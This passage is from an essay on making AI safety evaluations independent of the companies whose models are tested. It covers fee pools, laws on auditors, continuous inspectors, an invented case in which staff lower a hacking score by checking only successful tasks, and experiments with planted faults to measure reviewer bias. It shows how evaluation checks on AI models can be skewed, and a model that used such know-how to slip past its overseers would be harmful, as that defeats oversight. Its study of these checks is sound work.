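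Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular way of paying auditors, because they found little evidence on the alternatives. They do explain why evaluators struggle to stay independent without a pool. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An evaluator with five AI companies as equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each, and there are few other AI companies it could add as clients.

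The proposals also come from people with a stake in them. Several of Brundage's co-authors work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, and Kalkar and her colleagues work at evaluation organisations that could benefit from compulsory fees. Their stake is a reason to test the ideas rather than dismiss them.

Voluntary standards already include some of these safeguards. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation groups, requires evaluators who follow its standard to disclose financial dependence and forbids payment that depends on results. SecureBio says that it follows this standard and adds rules of its own. But a standard for evaluators can't make a company give them access. Developers decide who gets access to their models, and researchers who probe them without permission risk legal threats, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues propose letting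 evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a valid finding, so that a company couldn't pass by withholding information.

### Who could punish, and how fast

Honest reports changed what factories did in Gujarat because the state board could cut off their electricity. No law yet combines an independently chosen evaluator with a credible threat of penalties for AI companies. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets the state certify independent evaluators but doesn't require companies to use one. From 2028, Illinois requires large developers to "retain" an independent auditor for an annual audit, which presumably lets them choose the auditor. A bipartisan bill in Congress would require an assessment every six months by federally licensed evaluators.

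Other proposals would weaken the threat. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that he says Anthropic had been circulating. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only if the commerce secretary took a detailed case to one court in Washington, and the order would lapse after 45 days unless the government proved its case again. States could no longer require independent evaluations. Wiblin criticizes the draft but concedes that the government would keep other tools, such as export controls.

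Frequent model releases also leave little time for inspections. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average of about two months between releases at leading companies, so a three-week inspection that began after the final tests would take up about a third of the gap. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to work inside companies continuously. They recognise that evaluators may grow too friendly with company staff after years in the same office, and suggest rotating evaluators, making them wait before taking a job at the company, or having colleagues outside the company review their findings.

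### One release, decided twice

Suppose a company expects a new model to earn $500 million in its first six weeks. It tests the model on 40 simulated break-ins to computer networks. Under its policy, the company must delay release by six weeks and strengthen protections if the model has "substantial" hacking ability, which the staff take to mean completing 30% of the break-ins. The figures are invented.

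Under a typical current procedure, the company's own team runs the tests and finds that the model completed 14 of 40 tasks, or 35%. Nobody lies at any stage, but the team checks only the 14 successes for mistakes, not the 26 failures. It correctly finds that five of the completed tasks had a flaw that made them too easy. It drops them, which leaves 9 successes in 35 tasks, or 26%. An evaluator chosen by the company spends two weeks with the model and warns that it might do better with other tools. A panel of seven, five of whom own shares in the company, votes 5 to 2 to release the model.

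Under the redesigned procedure, the company files the list of tasks and the 30% threshold before training, along with a rule that two reviewers who don't know which tasks the model completed must check all 40 for flaws. An evaluator assigned by the common pool runs the tests. The reviewers find the same five easy tasks and seven that no attacker could have completed because the target server was down. Without those twelve, the model succeeded on 9 of 28 tasks, or 32%, which is above the threshold.

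| Step | Typical procedure | Redesigned procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "substantial" | Staff interpret it after seeing results | Filed before training |
| First to see the results | The company's team, with shares | The assigned evaluator |
| Search for flawed tasks | Among the successes only | Among all 40, without knowing the results |
| Score | 26% | 32% |
| Voters | Seven, five with shares | Five without shares, after hearing from those with them |
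| Outcome | Release on schedule | Six-week delay, unless the board overrules it in writing |

Neither score proves much, because with only 28 tasks, a result of 32% is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 18% to 51%. The filed plan should therefore specify what happens when a result is inconclusive, for example that the company must run another 100 tasks. The redesign could also speed up a release. If the model had completed only three tasks, the company could have released it with little argument.

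Even if the panel is right, the delay means the company would earn the $500 million later or lose part of it to a competitor, and users would wait for a model that might have done no harm. If the competitor were less careful, the delay could increase the overall risk, which is close to the argument Anthropic made when it rewrote its policy.

### How to measure an effect

Real releases are too rare to show whether a safeguard works. If five companies each released a model every two months, they would make about 30 release decisions a year, on very different models. Researchers could get more data by asking many people to rate the same evidence separately.

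They could remove the names from the safety files for two finished models, one from company A and one from company B. Staff at company A and outsiders without shares in either company would then rate how dangerous each model was, from 0 to 100, without seeing one another's answers. Company A's staff would probably recognise their own model, so the comparison has to allow for what they know and feel about it.

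| Invented average rating | Company A's model | Company B's model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's staff | 25 | 40 | −15 |
| Outsiders | 35 | 40 | −5 |

The outsiders also think company A's model is safer, by 5 points, so the staff's extra leniency towards it is (25 − 40) − (35 − 40) = −10 points. This could come from money, loyalty or better knowledge of the model. Comparing staff who own many shares with similar staff who own few would help to separate the effect of money from the other two, as would asking the same people again after they had sold their shares. Neither comparison would fully isolate the effect of money, because senior staff tend to own more shares and know more.

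The ratings would show a disagreement but not who was right, so some files need known answers. Kalkar and colleagues suggest testing evaluators the way forensic laboratories test their analysts, by mixing simulated cases into ordinary work so that nobody knows which are tests. Researchers could plant faults in some files, such as a monitoring system that misses a known kind of attack, and count how many faults the reviewers overlooked.

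They could then test a safeguard by randomly assigning reviews to the usual procedure or the new one. If reviewers missed 30% of the planted faults under the usual procedure and 15% under the new one, the researchers would need about 120 independent reviews under each procedure for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if the same few people did many reviews. Some files should contain no fault, since a procedure that makes reviewers object to everything would also catch every planted fault. The companies could start with files from models they have already released, so the test wouldn't delay any launch.
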